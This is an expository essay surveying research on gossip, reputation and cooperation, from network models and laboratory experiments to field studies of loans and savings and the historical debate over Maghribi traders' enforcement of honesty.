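The signals also have to be separate. If all cheaters were forgiven on the same day, Anna could cheat Clara and be readmitted along with Boris. Ali and Miller show that their scheme would then do no better than pairs acting alone. Ellison's amnesties could forgive everyone at once because they served a different purpose.

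### Warning the next person or cheating them

Lippert and Spagnolo (2004), in *Networks of Relations*, reached a similar conclusion with fixed payoffs and people who know only their neighbours. Suppose six people stand in a ring, and each values one neighbour but is tempted to cheat the other. Boris loses a net 1 by staying honest with Anna and gains a net 1.5 from his relationship with Clara. He will treat Anna well only if cheating her puts his relationship with Clara at risk soon enough.

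If punishment lasts forever, nobody in the ring sends a warning. When Boris cheats Anna, she loses the neighbour she valued, so she may as well cheat the neighbour she was already tempted to cheat. That person does the same, and the cheating spreads around the ring one person at a time. Boris still gets four more rounds with Clara before it reaches her. With a discount factor of 0.9, losing her after that lowers his payoff by 1.5 × 0.9⁴ = 0.98, which is less than the 1 he gains by cheating Anna, so he cheats her.

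If a warning travelled faster and left Boris only two more rounds with Clara, his loss would be 1.5 × 0.9² = 1.22, and he would stay honest. Lippert and Spagnolo show that people will send warnings if the punishment has an end. The cheater makes amends to his neighbours for a set number of rounds, and then everyone goes back to normal. Anna receives compensation and keeps her place in the network, so she prefers to warn the next person.

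When people can talk, the harshest threat is therefore no longer the best one. Spagnolo and Lippert conclude in the later version of their paper, *Networks of relations and Word-of-Mouth Communication*, that strategies based on contagion are then inferior because they discourage talking, which delays the punishment.

Lippert and Spagnolo also apply their model to a one-shot prisoner's dilemma between two members of a network. If everyone sees everything, the deal is safe as long as neither person would gain more by cheating than the surplus from their other relationships, which is the value left after subtracting what is already needed to keep people honest in them. In the jewel deal, Anna and Boris would each need a surplus of at least 2. If news travels slowly, they would each need more than 2, and how much more depends on where they are in the network.

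### Friends who agree too readily

People who are willing to gossip may still give a distorted account. In *Bandwidth and Echo* (2001), the sociologist Ronald Burt distinguished two views of closed networks. Most models of reputation are based on the bandwidth view, in which extra links carry extra information. In the echo view, people in casual conversation tend to mention what fits the listener's apparent opinion, so closed networks mainly strengthen the opinions people already hold.

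Suppose Anna complains to Clara that Boris was late with a parcel. Clara has bought from him twenty times and had trouble twice. To be sympathetic, she mentions only the two bad parcels. Everything she says is true, but Anna ends up with a worse opinion of Boris than Clara has. If Anna then talks to David and he responds the same way, she will think that three people have independently reached the same view.

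Burt's evidence comes from surveys of managers. In one he analysed with Marc Knez in the 1990s, managers named the colleagues they trusted and those who had made their work difficult. Mutual contacts were associated with more trust between people who were already close and more distrust between people who were not. If mutual contacts simply deterred bad behaviour, they should have been associated with less distrust in both cases.

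But accurate gossip could produce the same pattern. If Clara has good information about Boris, she will make Anna more certain of him when he is reliable and more wary when he isn't, and Anna will become close to him only in the first case. Telling an echo from good information requires knowing how the colleagues actually behaved, which surveys of opinion don't show. In his review chapter *Network Structure of Advantage* (2012), Burt still credits closed networks with generating trust and reputation, because they have more channels of communication.

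Listeners can compare several sources to guard against echoes, but in a closed group they may not be able to tell whether those sources formed their opinions separately. Suppose that Anna thinks there is a 50 percent chance that Boris is a cheat, and that each of her contacts judges people correctly 70 percent of the time. One bad report raises her estimate to 70 percent. Three bad reports raise it to 93 percent if the contacts formed their opinions separately. If two of them are repeating the third, her estimate should stay at 70 percent.

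People seem to take the independence of sources into account when they know about it. In experiments in 2006, Nicole Hess and Edward Hagen found that people believed gossip more when it came from several sources, and more still when those sources were independent. Repetition alone increased belief only among people who found the gossip uninteresting. People also believed gossip less when it was about a rival of the person telling it. These experiments measured what people believed, and they show that listeners can discount repeated reports if they recognise that the reports come from the same source. That is harder to recognise in real life than in a written scenario.

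Samu and Takács (2021), in *Evaluating mechanisms that could support credible reputations and cooperation*, note that some researchers favour asking independent sources, who may know different things, while others favour trusted sources from the listener's own network. Clara is a trusted source for Anna because she has a reason to be truthful with a friend, but her opinion may not be independent of what Anna has already heard.

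### How much talk produces agreement

Disagreement about reputations is a problem even if nobody intends to deceive. If Clara refuses to help Boris because she thinks he is dishonest, people who think he is honest may hold it against her. Theorists often avoid this difficulty by assuming that gossip quickly brings everyone to the same view. Kawakatsu, Kessinger and Plotkin (2024) worked out how much gossip is needed to reach that agreement in *A mechanistic model of gossip, reputations, and cooperation*.

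They compared two forms of gossip, one in which people consult randomly chosen peers and one in which they all consult a single source. The two are mathematically equivalent once the amount of gossip is suitably converted. In both, cooperation becomes stable only above a minimum amount of gossip, which depends on the benefits and costs of helping, the rule people use to judge each other and how often they make mistakes.

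A simplified calculation shows how copying reduces disagreement. Suppose that five people in a group of ten think Boris is honest and five think he is a cheat. Two people chosen at random then disagree 56 percent of the time. In each conversation, one randomly chosen person adopts the opinion of another. This lowers the expected disagreement by 1/45 of its current value, where 45 is the number of possible pairs in the group. After 45 conversations, each person has listened four or five times on average, and two people chosen at random disagree about 20 percent of the time. For a similar reduction in a group of 100, each person would have to listen to gossip about Boris alone about 50 times.

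Talking can't remove all the disagreement if people sometimes mishear. If one message in twenty reached the listener as its opposite, the average disagreement between two people in the group of ten would settle at 25 percent, however long they talked. With one message in a hundred misheard, it would settle at about 8 percent.

Biased gossip is different because it can shift everyone's opinions in the same direction. Kawakatsu and colleagues found that bias can help or hinder cooperation, depending on its direction and size. For example, if people tend to pass on good opinions and soften bad ones, fewer honest people will lose help because of a mistake, but cheats will also keep a good reputation more easily.

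Gossip can also lead a group to agree on a false opinion. In the simplified model, the chance that everyone ends up holding an opinion equals the share of people who held it at the start. If Boris is honest but three people out of ten start out thinking he is a cheat, there is a 30 percent chance that the whole group will come to think so. A shared opinion, even a false one, may be enough for a norm of refusing to help cheats to work smoothly, since everyone will agree about whom to refuse. But it won't deter Boris from cheating unless his conduct affects people's initial opinions of him.

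### What people say about each other

Everyday gossip contains the kind of information these models depend on. For *Gossip and reputation in everyday life* (2021), Terence Dores Cruz and colleagues asked 309 people in the Netherlands to report gossip they had sent or received over ten days. The participants recorded 5,284 instances. They often gossiped about how cooperative someone was, in ways that reduced the risk of retaliation. People who heard gossip overwhelmingly believed it and changed their opinion of the person it was about accordingly. When their opinion improved, they were more willing to help that person and less inclined to avoid them.

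The researchers could not establish whether the gossip was true because they had only the participants' own reports. Widespread belief in gossip makes true gossip more useful, but it also makes false gossip more damaging. Participants also reported what they intended to do, and they may have acted differently when helping required a sacrifice.

In the laboratory, researchers can compare gossip with what people did. In *Scarce and directly beneficial reputations support cooperation* (Samu, Számadó and Takács, 2020), participants played prisoner's dilemmas and could then choose to send a happy, neutral or sad face to describe another player. The faces mostly matched the behaviour the senders had seen. But participants sent only 52 percent of the messages they could have, even though the people who knew most about a defection were often its victims.

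The researchers also varied the rating system. In some groups, players had a fixed budget of reputation points to distribute, and in some, a good rating earned money. Cooperation rose significantly only in groups with both features, from 21 percent before gossip was possible to 33 percent in the first round with it, but soon fell back. Players in those groups also sent more negative messages about people with high ratings, as one would expect if some were trying to damage their rivals.

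### Second opinions and returned gossip

Samu and Takács tested two possible safeguards against such dishonesty. They recruited 234 students in Budapest for 12 sessions, most with 20 people. In each round, everyone played two prisoner's dilemmas with different partners. Defecting against a cooperator earned 2,000 forints, mutual cooperation 1,500 and mutual defection 500, while cooperating with a defector earned nothing. After five rounds, participants could also send faces about each other and rate how much they trusted each other from 0 to 100.

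The researchers gave players a reason to lie by putting each one in competition with five rivals. Players gained or lost 20 forints in half the sessions, and 2 in the other half, for every point by which their average rating differed from that of their rivals. In some sessions, players could ask for a second opinion about the same person. In others, they could send gossip back to whoever had just gossiped to them, which was meant to imitate how friends exchange confidences. Control sessions had gossip but neither option.

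| | Cooperation | Average trust rating | Gossip opportunities used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 41.8% | 47.9 | 95.4% |
| Returned gossip | 40.3% | 41.8 | 90.3% |
| Second opinions | 30.9% | 37.5 | 74.1% |

Neither safeguard raised cooperation. Across all sessions, cooperation averaged 39 percent before gossip was possible, rose to 52 percent when gossip began, and fell to 30 percent by the end. The low figure for second opinions comes from only four sessions, so one or two unusual groups may account for much of the gap.

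Dishonesty alone doesn't explain the decline. Players did send more negative messages about rivals, and second opinions prevented this only when competition was weak. Otherwise, the messages broadly matched what people had done. Listeners believed them, except that they gave no significant weight to negative messages from people they distrusted. They were also more likely to cooperate with partners who had good ratings, and people who had cooperated more in the past received more cooperation. The system identified cooperative people well enough, but many players still preferred to defect.

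Second opinions may have made people more doubtful. Players often received conflicting reports about the same person, and they sent fewer very positive messages about people they trusted. They also seemed unconvinced when several reports were all negative. Comparing sources can expose a lie, but it can also leave a listener unsure about someone who has done nothing wrong.

Cooperation was higher under strong competition (44 percent) than under weak competition (32 percent), although strong competition was expected to do harm. This is perhaps because it made a good reputation worth more. Samu and Takács estimate that partners rated a player who cooperated about 18 points higher than one who defected. This difference raises a player's average rating from the 19 other people in a session by almost one point, which was worth 19 forints a round under strong competition and 2 under weak competition.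 Both sums are small compared with the 500 forints gained by defecting against a cooperator, but ratings carried over from round to round, and gossip could spread the effect to other players.

The experiment tests cross-checking severely, but it is a weak test of whether friends gossip truthfully. Players knew each other only by made-up names, and returning a smiling face to a stranger creates little of the loyalty that might keep Clara honest with Anna. The experiment also had no sessions in which people kept playing without gossip. Cooperation usually declines in repeated games of this kind, so it might have fallen further if nobody had been able to talk.

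### Buying a better record

Cheats can also tamper with their own reputations, as sellers do when they pay for favourable reviews. In *Cooperation Survives and Cheating Pays in a Dynamic Network Structure with Unreliable Reputation*, Antonioni, Sánchez and Tomassini (2016) let 140 students in Lausanne tamper with their reputations. The students played in groups of 20 for 30 rounds, then started again for another 30. The payoffs were the same as in Cuesta and colleagues' game, and players could likewise drop neighbours and form new links.

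Each player had a public score from 0 to 5, the number of times they had cooperated in their last five moves. For 60 of the students, the score was always accurate. The other 80 could raise theirs by paying 4 points per unit, and everyone in their groups knew this. Each increase lasted one round. A player who had cooperated once in five moves could therefore pay 8 points a round to look like someone who had cooperated three times. That is less than the 10 points he would get by defecting against a single cooperative neighbour.

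Average cooperation was about the same whether or not players could buy a better score, falling from around 60 percent to around 50 percent. When scores were for sale, about 60 percent of players rarely or never bought one. The rest, whom Antonioni and colleagues called cheaters, bought at least half a unit per round on average and cooperated less. Most cheaters aimed for a score of about 3, which was good enough to keep their neighbours without costing too much.

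The cheaters earned more than the honest players, even after paying for their scores. They earned about as much as the average person in the groups with accurate scores, so the honest players bore the cost of the fraud. The Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0 to 1, was 0.37 when scores were for sale and 0.27 when they were not.

The unchanged average doesn't rule out a fairly large difference in cooperation, because only three groups had accurate scores and only four had scores for sale. Players also chose whether to buy, so comparing cheaters with honest players doesn't show how much of the cheaters' income came from the false scores and how much from defecting more often. Finally, players never learned what each neighbour had done to them, so they could not check a score against their own experience. If they had known, they could at least have dropped the neighbours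 who defected against them.

The price of a false score also mattered. When Antonioni and colleagues charged 9 points per unit in a trial session, very few people paid. They expected that a very low price would have made the scores almost worthless. This suggests that reputation scores can stay useful despite some fraud if faking them costs nearly as much as it brings in. Similarly, Fonseca and Peters (2018) concluded from their experiments that gossip can promote trust without being perfectly accurate.

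Uncertainty did more harm in Gallo, Riyanto and colleagues' experiment with changing networks. Players who were unsure whether someone had defected were slower to cut that person off, particularly if the network changed quickly, and cooperative people found it harder to form their own groups. If Clara similarly doubts what Anna tells her, she may keep buying from Boris even though she would have left him if she had seen the fraud herself.

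## Fear of exposure, choice of partner or care for friends?

Suppose a survey found that people who share many contacts seldom cheat each other. Boris might be honest with Anna because Clara would hear about it if he cheated. But Anna might deal with him only because Clara has already told her that he is reliable. He might simply care about Anna. Or he might be honest with everyone and have mostly honest friends, in which case honest people would tend to share contacts. The survey results would be the same in all four cases, but the threat of gossip keeps Boris honest only in the first.

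Choosing partners well can greatly increase the share of honest deals without making anyone more honest. If five of ten sellers cheat, buyers who pick sellers at random get an honest deal half the time. If their friends tell them which five to avoid, every deal will be honest.

| Explanation | What would point to it |
|---|---|
| Fear of consequences | The same person treats the same partner better when other people, or the partner, will find out |
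| Learning who is reliable | People with good information avoid cheats, but the cheats are no more honest than before |
| Concern for the other person | People treat friends better than strangers even when nobody will ever know |
| Similarity | People treat strangers as well as they treat friends, and friends resemble each other in how they treat strangers |

### Giving in secret

Leider, Möbius and colleagues (2009), in *Directed Altruism and Enforced Reciprocity in Social Networks*, separated concern for friends from expected consequences by letting students give money away in secret. They first asked the 806 residents of two Harvard dormitories to name their ten best friends, and 569 took part. Some months later, nearly 200 of these students divided 50 tokens between themselves and other students, who had no say in the split. In the main version, a token was worth 10 cents to the giver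 and 30 cents to the recipient.

Each student made choices for an unnamed resident of the same dormitory and for several named students, ranging from a direct friend to someone at least four steps away in the network. For every recipient, the student made one choice that would stay secret and one that both of them would learn about if the researchers picked it for payment. The table shows the average number of tokens given.

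| Recipient | Choice stays secret | Both learn the choice | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friend | 19.2 | 24.3 | 5.1 |
| Friend of a friend | 16.8 | 21.7 | 4.9 |
| Three steps away | 15.1 | 19.8 | 4.7 |
| Four steps away | 12.2 | 14.8 | 2.6 |
| Unnamed student | 17.4 | 19.9 | 2.5 |

Leider and colleagues measured baseline generosity by the 17.4 tokens given secretly to an unnamed student. They estimated that friendship added 52 percent of that amount and the prospect of future dealings another 24 percent. On these figures, students gave more to friends mainly because they cared about them, and the prospect of future dealings mattered about half as much.

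The percentages are larger than the simple averages suggest. They come from a statistical model that allows for people who gave zero but wished to give even less, and they compare friends with distant students whose names the giver knew. In the table, friends received 7 more tokens in secret than those distant students, or 40 percent of the baseline, but only 1.8 more than an unnamed student. Disclosure raised gifts to friends by 2.5 tokens more than gifts to distant students, or 15 percent of the baseline.

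Students might have given more when their gifts were disclosed just to look generous. To test this, Leider and colleagues included a version in which a token was worth 30 cents to the giver and only 10 cents to the recipient. Students who wanted to impress friends had as much reason to give as in the main version, but those who expected a favour in return had less, because no repayment could leave both better off. In this version, disclosure raised gifts to friends by no more than gifts to distant students. Secret gifts were still larger for friends, as one would expect if students cared about them.

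Anna and Boris are not friends, so the figures for friends of friends fit them better. In the main version, by the model's estimate, students giving in secret gave friends of friends only slightly more than they gave distant students, and the difference could easily be due to chance. But disclosure added a statistically significant amount, equal to 18 percent of baseline generosity. That would suggest that people who merely share a friend treat each other well because of the possible consequences and not out of affection.

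A second experiment gave the opposite result for friends of friends, like Anna and Boris. Leider and colleagues gave each of 776 students $45 and asked how much they would pay for another student to receive $30. When choices were secret, social closeness raised generosity towards friends of friends by 36 percent of the baseline, a significant effect. Disclosure added 13 percent, which was not significant. The two experiments do agree about friends.

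The researchers also tested whether shared friends matter in themselves. Among direct friends in the main version, each additional separate route between two students, such as one more friend in common, was associated with a gift 0.68 tokens larger when both students would learn the choice. The estimate adjusts for how much time the two spent together and for what the giver had given the same friend in secret. The second adjustment removes much of the effect of affection, which surveys of borrowing, including the one in Peru, could not do. But students chose their own friends, and those with many friends in common may have expected more chances to return a favour.

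Leider and colleagues explain this with social collateral, which here secures the favour that the recipient owes in return. The experiment therefore supports the idea that friendships can secure a debt, but no participant could cheat.

### What the power to exclude changes

Experiments in which people repeatedly choose their partners tend to mix deterrence with selection, because cooperators leave defectors while defectors try to avoid being left. Feinberg, Willer and Schultz (2014), in *Gossip and Ostracism Promote Cooperation in Groups*, offer a way to separate some of these effects. They ran nine laboratory sessions with 24 people each, 216 in total. In each round, participants in groups of four each decided how many of 10 points to put into a common fund. The researchers doubled the fund and divided it equally, so each point a person contributed returned only half a point to that person.

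Everyone played three games of six rounds, in random order. In the first game, participants moved to a new group after each round. In the second, they could also send a note about one member of their old group to that person's next partners. In the third, the new partners could also vote to exclude someone after reading the notes. No two people met more than once in the same game, and everyone received a new code letter for each game, so victims could not retaliate themselves and nobody carried a reputation from one game to another.

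| | Average contribution in round 1, out of 10 | Average total over six rounds, out of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| No gossip | 4.91 | 17.54 |
| Gossip | 6.01 | 29.79 |
| Gossip and exclusion | 6.80 | 42.89 |

Feinberg and colleagues counted an excluded person's contribution as zero, so each exclusion lowered the total. Removing selfish people therefore could not have produced the highest total by itself. The people who remained must have contributed more than they would have in the other games, either because they feared exclusion or because they expected their partners to contribute too.

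The first round helps show how much of the increase came from anticipation. No one had yet received a note or excluded anybody, but people already gave 1.9 points more than in the game without gossip. Over all six rounds, the gap averaged 4.2 points per round. If anticipation had added the same 1.9 points in every round, it would account for a little less than half of the increase. The true share could be larger, since people may have come to fear exclusion more after seeing it happen. Even in the first round, some people may have contributed because they thought the threat would make others contribute, not because they feared it themselves.

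People then used the notes to choose their partners. When they could write a note, they did so more than 80 percent of the time, mostly about people who had given less than the rest of their group. The worse the notes about a person, the more likely the next group was to exclude that person. Contributions rose over the six rounds in the game with exclusion but fell in the other two games. Feinberg and colleagues suggest that gossip alone could not keep contributions up because people who are warned about a selfish partner they cannot avoid have a reason to hold back.

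Exclusion left the return on contributing unchanged. If a group excluded someone, the researchers multiplied the fund by 1.5 instead of 2 and divided it among three people, so each contributor still got back half a point for every point contributed. The three could earn at most 15 points each, compared with 20 in a full group. Early exclusions therefore lowered groups' earnings, and this game had the highest average individual earnings only from the fifth round.

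People who had been excluded contributed 2.86 points more in the round after their exclusion than in the round before it, while people who had not been excluded increased their contributions by only 0.26 points over the same period. Feinberg and colleagues conclude that exclusion reformed them. Some of this increase would probably have occurred anyway. Groups tended to exclude people who had just given unusually little, and someone who gives 2 points in one round has much more room to increase than someone who gives 9. A better comparison would be with equally selfish people whose groups happened to let them stay.

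### When a friend would have to pay

In the Peruvian survey of informal loans, friends may have lent to each other out of affection or because they had leverage over the borrower. In *Measuring Trust in Peruvian Shantytowns*, Karlan, Mobius and colleagues (2010) returned to the same two communities with an experiment designed to measure how much a friend is worth and why.

They recruited about 25 residents of each community as possible cosigners, who would be responsible for a loan if the borrower failed to repay it. Every household then received a card listing the cosigners and the interest rate the household would pay with each. Rates were lower with cosigners who were further away in the household's network, by a randomly chosen 0.125 to 0.75 percentage points a month for each step. Borrowers therefore had to decide whether to ask a friend or save money by asking someone they hardly knew.

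The programme made 128 loans, and direct friends cosigned 53 percent of them. Borrowers chose more distant cosigners when distance brought a larger discount, but they still gave up a good deal of money to have a friend cosign. Karlan and colleagues calculate that having a friend rather than a friend of a friend as cosigner was worth about 2.9 percentage points of interest a month, or 18 percent of the face value of a six-month loan.

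That figure assumes that the whole loan was outstanding for six months. Borrowers repaid part of the capital every month, so if the bank charged interest only on what they still owed, the saving would be closer to 10 percent. The estimate also depends on how strongly borrowers responded to interest rates, which the data do not show precisely. Whatever its size, it covers every reason to prefer a friend, including the embarrassment of asking a near-stranger.

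After the loans had been approved, the researchers used a second random draw to release some cosigners from half of their responsibility, and told both the cosigner and the borrower by letter. Borrowers whose cosigner was a direct friend repaid about 20 percent more if the friend was still fully responsible. The release made no difference when the cosigner was not a friend.

Borrowers with friends as cosigners evidently cared whether the friend would have to pay, but could have had either of two reasons. Suppose Boris still owes 600 soles and Clara is his cosigner. If he defaults, she has to pay the 600 and will end their friendship unless he reimburses her. The friendship is worth 700 to him, so he would pay her back and gain nothing by defaulting. If the bank released Clara from half the debt, he would have to reimburse her only 300 and would gain 300 by defaulting.

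Suppose instead that Clara would forgive him everything, but he minds each sol she loses as much as if it were his own. Defaulting on the full debt would save him 600 soles, but he would regret her loss as much as losing 600 himself. After her release, the regret would be equivalent to losing 300, so defaulting would again leave him 300 better off. Social collateral and altruism thus predict the same change in repayment. A third possibility is that Clara presses him less to repay when she has less to lose.

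To tell the first two apart, researchers would have to vary whether Clara finds out who caused her loss. If she lost the money without learning that Boris had defaulted, the threat to the friendship would disappear but his concern for her would remain. The Vietnamese credit-card trial did roughly the reverse by varying exposure when the friend had no money to lose. Its result shows that exposure can matter by itself, but not how much it mattered in Peru.

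Karlan and colleagues suggest that the release made no difference among people who were not friends because these cosigners backed only borrowers they knew to be reliable, who would repay regardless. Cosigners could also accept riskier borrowers among their friends, since they had some means of making them pay. If so, learning about reliability and fear of consequences both mattered in the same communities, but for different pairs of people. The evidence is thin, because direct friends cosigned only 68 loans and Karlan and colleagues describe their draft as preliminary.

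### A witness to one's savings

*Social Networks, Reputation, and Commitment* (Breza and Chandrasekhar, 2019) reports an experiment in 60 villages in Karnataka, where villagers set themselves a six-month savings goal and opened a bank or post office account. Some of them also had a monitor, another villager who learned every two weeks how much they had saved. The monitor might spread this news, but was neither a victim nor a guarantor. In half of the villages, the researchers assigned monitors at random.

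Researchers visited savers without monitors just as often and reminded them of their goals in the same way, so the comparison isolates the effect of having another villager know about their saving. In the villages with random assignment, people with monitors saved 36 percent more in total, with a 90 percent range from 5 to 76 percent. This total included other accounts and cash kept at home, so the increase did not come just from moving money between them.

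A monitor one standard deviation more central in the network raised savings by about 14 percent, and one who was a standard deviation closer to the saver raised them by about 16 percent. In Breza and Chandrasekhar's explanation, a central monitor can tell more people, while a close one tells people whom the saver is likely to meet. In the earlier formula for deterrence, centrality raises the number of contacts who hear, and closeness raises how much each contact is worth.

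Other evidence supports this explanation. Sixty-three percent of monitors told others about the saver's progress, and 40 percent of savers heard gossip about themselves. Fifteen months after the experiment ended, villagers' opinions of how responsible a saver was still depended partly on how central the saver's monitor had been. In a separate survey of 128 people from other villages, most said they would rather give a supervisor's job to someone who had saved a lot than to someone who had saved little, though the preference was much weaker for manual labour. Savers could therefore reasonably expect to benefit from a reputation for responsibility.

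Kindness may still account for part of the effect. The researchers paid each monitor 50 rupees if the saver reached half the goal and another 150 if the saver reached all of it, together more than a tenth of a typical goal. A saver who was fond of the monitor therefore had a reason to save unrelated to gossip, and this reason would be stronger when the two were close. A close monitor could also encourage the saver more often. The effect of centrality is harder to explain in these ways, and it remained when the researchers controlled for caste, elite status and other characteristics. But they did not assign centrality itself, and well-connected villagers may differ in ways that the survey missed. Breza and Chandrasekhar caution that forces other than reputation could have been at work.

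This is the best evidence here that people behave differently when a well-placed acquaintance is watching. However, it concerns self-discipline, and a villager who fails to save does not gain at anyone else's expense. The temptation to cheat a stranger might be harder to resist, or it might be easier because cheating is more shameful than failing to save.

### Judging people by their friends

Similarity could produce honest dealing among people with shared contacts even if nobody gossiped. In Leider and colleagues' study, students did resemble their friends, but only slightly. When the recipient was unnamed, students who gave nothing had friends who gave 17.0 tokens on average, while students who gave at least 38 tokens had friends who gave 21.4. Similarity also can't explain why the same student gave more to a friend than to a stranger.

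*You Are Who Your Friends Are* (Winter and Kataria, 2013) used trust games with students in Jena to test whether friends are equally honest and whether other people expect them to be. Each trustor played with two trustees in turn, knowing whether the two were friends or strangers to each other. If the trustor kept her money, both players got 7 euros. If she trusted the trustee and the trustee honoured that trust, both got 11. If the trustee abused it, the trustee got 17 and she got 5.

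When the second trustee could not see what the first had done, friends made the same choice about as often as strangers (17 of 39 pairs, compared with 8 of 20). When the second trustee could see it, friends made the same choice in 16 of 20 pairs and strangers in 10 of 20 (p = 0.047). A common correction for small samples would raise that p-value to about 0.10. If friends did behave more alike, it seems to be because the second trustee copied the first, and copying can spread cheating as well as honesty.

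After seeing the first trustee honour or abuse their trust, trustors changed their estimate of the second trustee's honesty by about the same amount whether the two trustees were friends or strangers. But their choices differed between the two cases, so they did treat a person's friends as relevant.

| What the first trustee did | Trusted the second trustee, a friend of the first | Trusted the second trustee, a stranger to the first |
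|---|---|---|
| Honoured trust | 13 of 15 | 11 of 16 |
| Abused trust | 5 of 24 | 10 of 24 |

Neither row alone shows a significant difference. In the two rows combined, trustors matched the first trustee's conduct when dealing with the second in 82 percent of cases if the two trustees were friends and in about 63 percent if they were strangers (p = 0.05). Winter and Kataria call this indirect tit-for-tat, in which people reward or punish someone for what that person's friend did.

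Punishing a friend in this way can cost the trustor money. With these payoffs, trusting pays on average if the chance of honesty is above one third. A trustor who put it at 40 percent would expect 7.40 euros from trusting, compared with 7 euros from refusing. But the contrast between beliefs and choices may not be real. The estimates of how much friendship affected beliefs were so imprecise that a person's friends could have changed trustors' beliefs about that person's honesty by as much as 20 or 30 percentage points without the experiment detecting it. In that case, trustors may have refused because they expected to be cheated.

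Either way, Boris's fraud could make Anna trust his friend David less. David would then have a reason of his own to keep Boris honest, even if he would never end their friendship over a wrong done to Anna. He might also find it easier not to tell Anna that he knows Boris.

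## Did reputation among merchants work without courts?

In the eleventh century, a merchant in Fustat (Old Cairo) could sell goods in Palermo, Sicily, through an agent there. The agent could report a lower price than he had received and keep the difference. The sums were often large, and the merchant might never use that agent again.

The best-known study of this problem concerns the Maghribis, Jewish traders from Spain, Sicily and North Africa west of Egypt. Many of their letters survive because a synagogue in Fustat had a storeroom, or geniza, for discarded writings that might contain the name of God. The historian Moshe Gil published 818 documents about these and other Jewish traders, mostly letters between merchants and agents.

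The economist Avner Greif argued in 1989 that reputation kept the agents honest. In *Contract Enforceability and Economic Institutions in Early Trade* (1993), he called the arrangement a coalition. Merchants hired agents from within the group, reported misconduct in their letters, and refused to hire anyone who had cheated another member. An agent who stole from one merchant therefore risked losing work from all of them.

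### The wage that keeps an agent honest

In Greif's model, all agents are equally willing to cheat. Each season a merchant pays an agent a wage, and the agent either does the job or steals. Merchants fire agents who steal, but they sometimes let honest ones go too, for example because trade has moved to another port.

Take a simplified version in which Anna is a merchant and Boris is her agent. Stealing would bring him 10, and the wage is W, both measured over and above what he could earn in other work. His discount factor is δ = 0.9. Anna needs him for only one voyage, so she can't punish him by firing him. In each later season when he is out of work, another merchant hires him with probability h if his record is clean and c if he has cheated. He will be honest if

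W ≥ 10 × (1 − δ + δc)/(1 − δ + δh).

If h and c are both 0.5, Anna has to pay Boris 10, as much as he could steal. She needs to pay only 3.45 if c falls to 0.1, and 1.82 if nobody hires cheats. The wage falls because Boris would lose more future work by stealing.

Clara, another merchant, lost nothing when Boris cheated Anna, and in this model she learns nothing about his character from the theft. But if she expects everyone else to shun him, she would have to pay him more to keep him honest, because he has no career left to protect. The table gives the lowest wages that ensure honesty when h is 0.5 and no other merchant hires cheats.

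| Chance that an honest agent's job ends each season | Wage for an agent with a clean record | Wage for a known cheat |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 50% | 1.41 | 5.50 |
| 100% | 1.82 | 10.00 |

For a single voyage, hiring Boris, a known cheat, would cost Clara more than five times as much as hiring an honest agent. This gives her a selfish reason to punish him, which third parties often lack. If she wanted a permanent agent, the two would cost the same and she would have no reason to avoid Boris. The model therefore works best for brief employment, the case closest to a one-shot encounter.

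The belief that others will shun a cheat is self-fulfilling. If merchants expected only the victim to react, Boris would find work as easily as anyone else, and Clara could hire him for the same wage as an honest agent. Greif thought that the Maghribis expected others to shun a cheat, while the merchants of twelfth-century Genoa expected only the victim to react, which led the Genoese to rely more on courts.

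### Five cases in the letters

In *Contract Enforcement, Institutions and Social Capital*, the Cambridge economists Edwards and Ogilvie (2008) reexamined the letters and found that Greif had cited only five cases that might show collective punishment. People other than the victim reportedly acted against the accused in just two of them.

In 1055 Abun ben Zedaka, a trader in Jerusalem, wrote to a correspondent in Alexandria that people were accusing him of taking a Maghribi gentleman's money. Greif reported that merchants as far away as Sicily then cancelled their dealings with him. Edwards and Ogilvie objected that Abun mentioned no merchants in Sicily and did not say that the money came from trade. The only person who had clearly stopped writing to him was Nahray, a merchant in Fustat, who was doing business with him again within four years. Edwards and Ogilvie also took a reference to a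 "court" to mean that Abun's accusers had taken legal action.

In *The Maghribi traders*, Greif (2012) replied that the original word was *majlis*, which could mean any place where people gathered. In another letter, Abun complained that nobody in the region would trade in partnership with him. Greif also quoted the historian Jessica Goldberg, whose work both sides use. She concluded that Abun cleared his name but had little success keeping or extending his network. Greif could say only that the correspondent in Alexandria had relatives in Sicily and had probably told them. There is therefore fairly good evidence that merchants shunned Abun, but not that the news crossed the Mediterranean.

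The other case dates from around 1040. Ya'qub ibn 'Allan, a merchant in Fustat, accused his Tunisian agent, Yahya ben Musa, of keeping the proceeds of a sale. Yahya wrote that people had turned against him and that those who owed him money were withholding it. Merchants could punish him this way because they held some of his money. Most Maghribi agents were in the same position. Greif found that 71 percent of the traders who appear repeatedly in the records acted as both merchants and agents, compared with 21 percent in mid-twelfth-century Genoa.

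Edwards and Ogilvie later argued that the withheld money was owed to the estate of Yahya's father and that the hostility had nothing to do with the quarrel over the sale. Greif answered that Ya'qub was Yahya's main opponent in both the letter and the court papers, and that Yahya was liable for his father's debts anyway.

In the remaining three cases, traders worried about reputation but no outsider punished anyone. Samhun ben Da'ud complained that letters condemning him had reached everyone, but the letters came from his own unpaid creditors. Maymun ben Khalfa defended another merchant's agent and wrote that the quarrel worried everyone. Khalluf ben Musa shared a profit on pepper with a partner he was about to leave. Greif thinks he did so to protect his name among other traders, while Edwards and Ogilvie think he wanted to end a difficult partnership smoothly. Khalluf also told this partner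 that he would never have joined him if he had listened to what people said, so he had evidently heard bad reports and joined him anyway.

Two cases are not many for a collection of this size. Greif points out that how often people enforce a rule is a poor guide to how well it deters people from breaking it, since a threat that works rarely has to be carried out. But the same is true of lawsuits, so the small number of lawsuits against agents does not by itself show that courts were unimportant.

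### How much the traders used courts

Edwards and Ogilvie argued that the Maghribis had plenty of legal help. Traders registered agreements and certified accounts in Jewish courts, and sometimes turned to Muslim judges. In some disputes, the Muslim authorities sent soldiers to make a debtor pay. Gil had concluded that business associations generally rested on a deed drawn up by a court, and S. D. Goitein, another leading scholar of the documents, had written that merchants organised overseas trade largely through partnerships.

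Greif had already acknowledged that the Maghribis used courts, but he argued that they seldom used them against agents. When he checked the references in Edwards and Ogilvie's published article, he found at most four lawsuits between Maghribis over an agent's conduct. Records of other disputes are common, so we would expect more of these lawsuits to survive if the traders had routinely sued their agents. In a set of 105 legal documents about partnerships, about 35 concern long-distance trade, and none of these clearly records a dispute with an agent. Of the other 70, 22 record a legal dispute.

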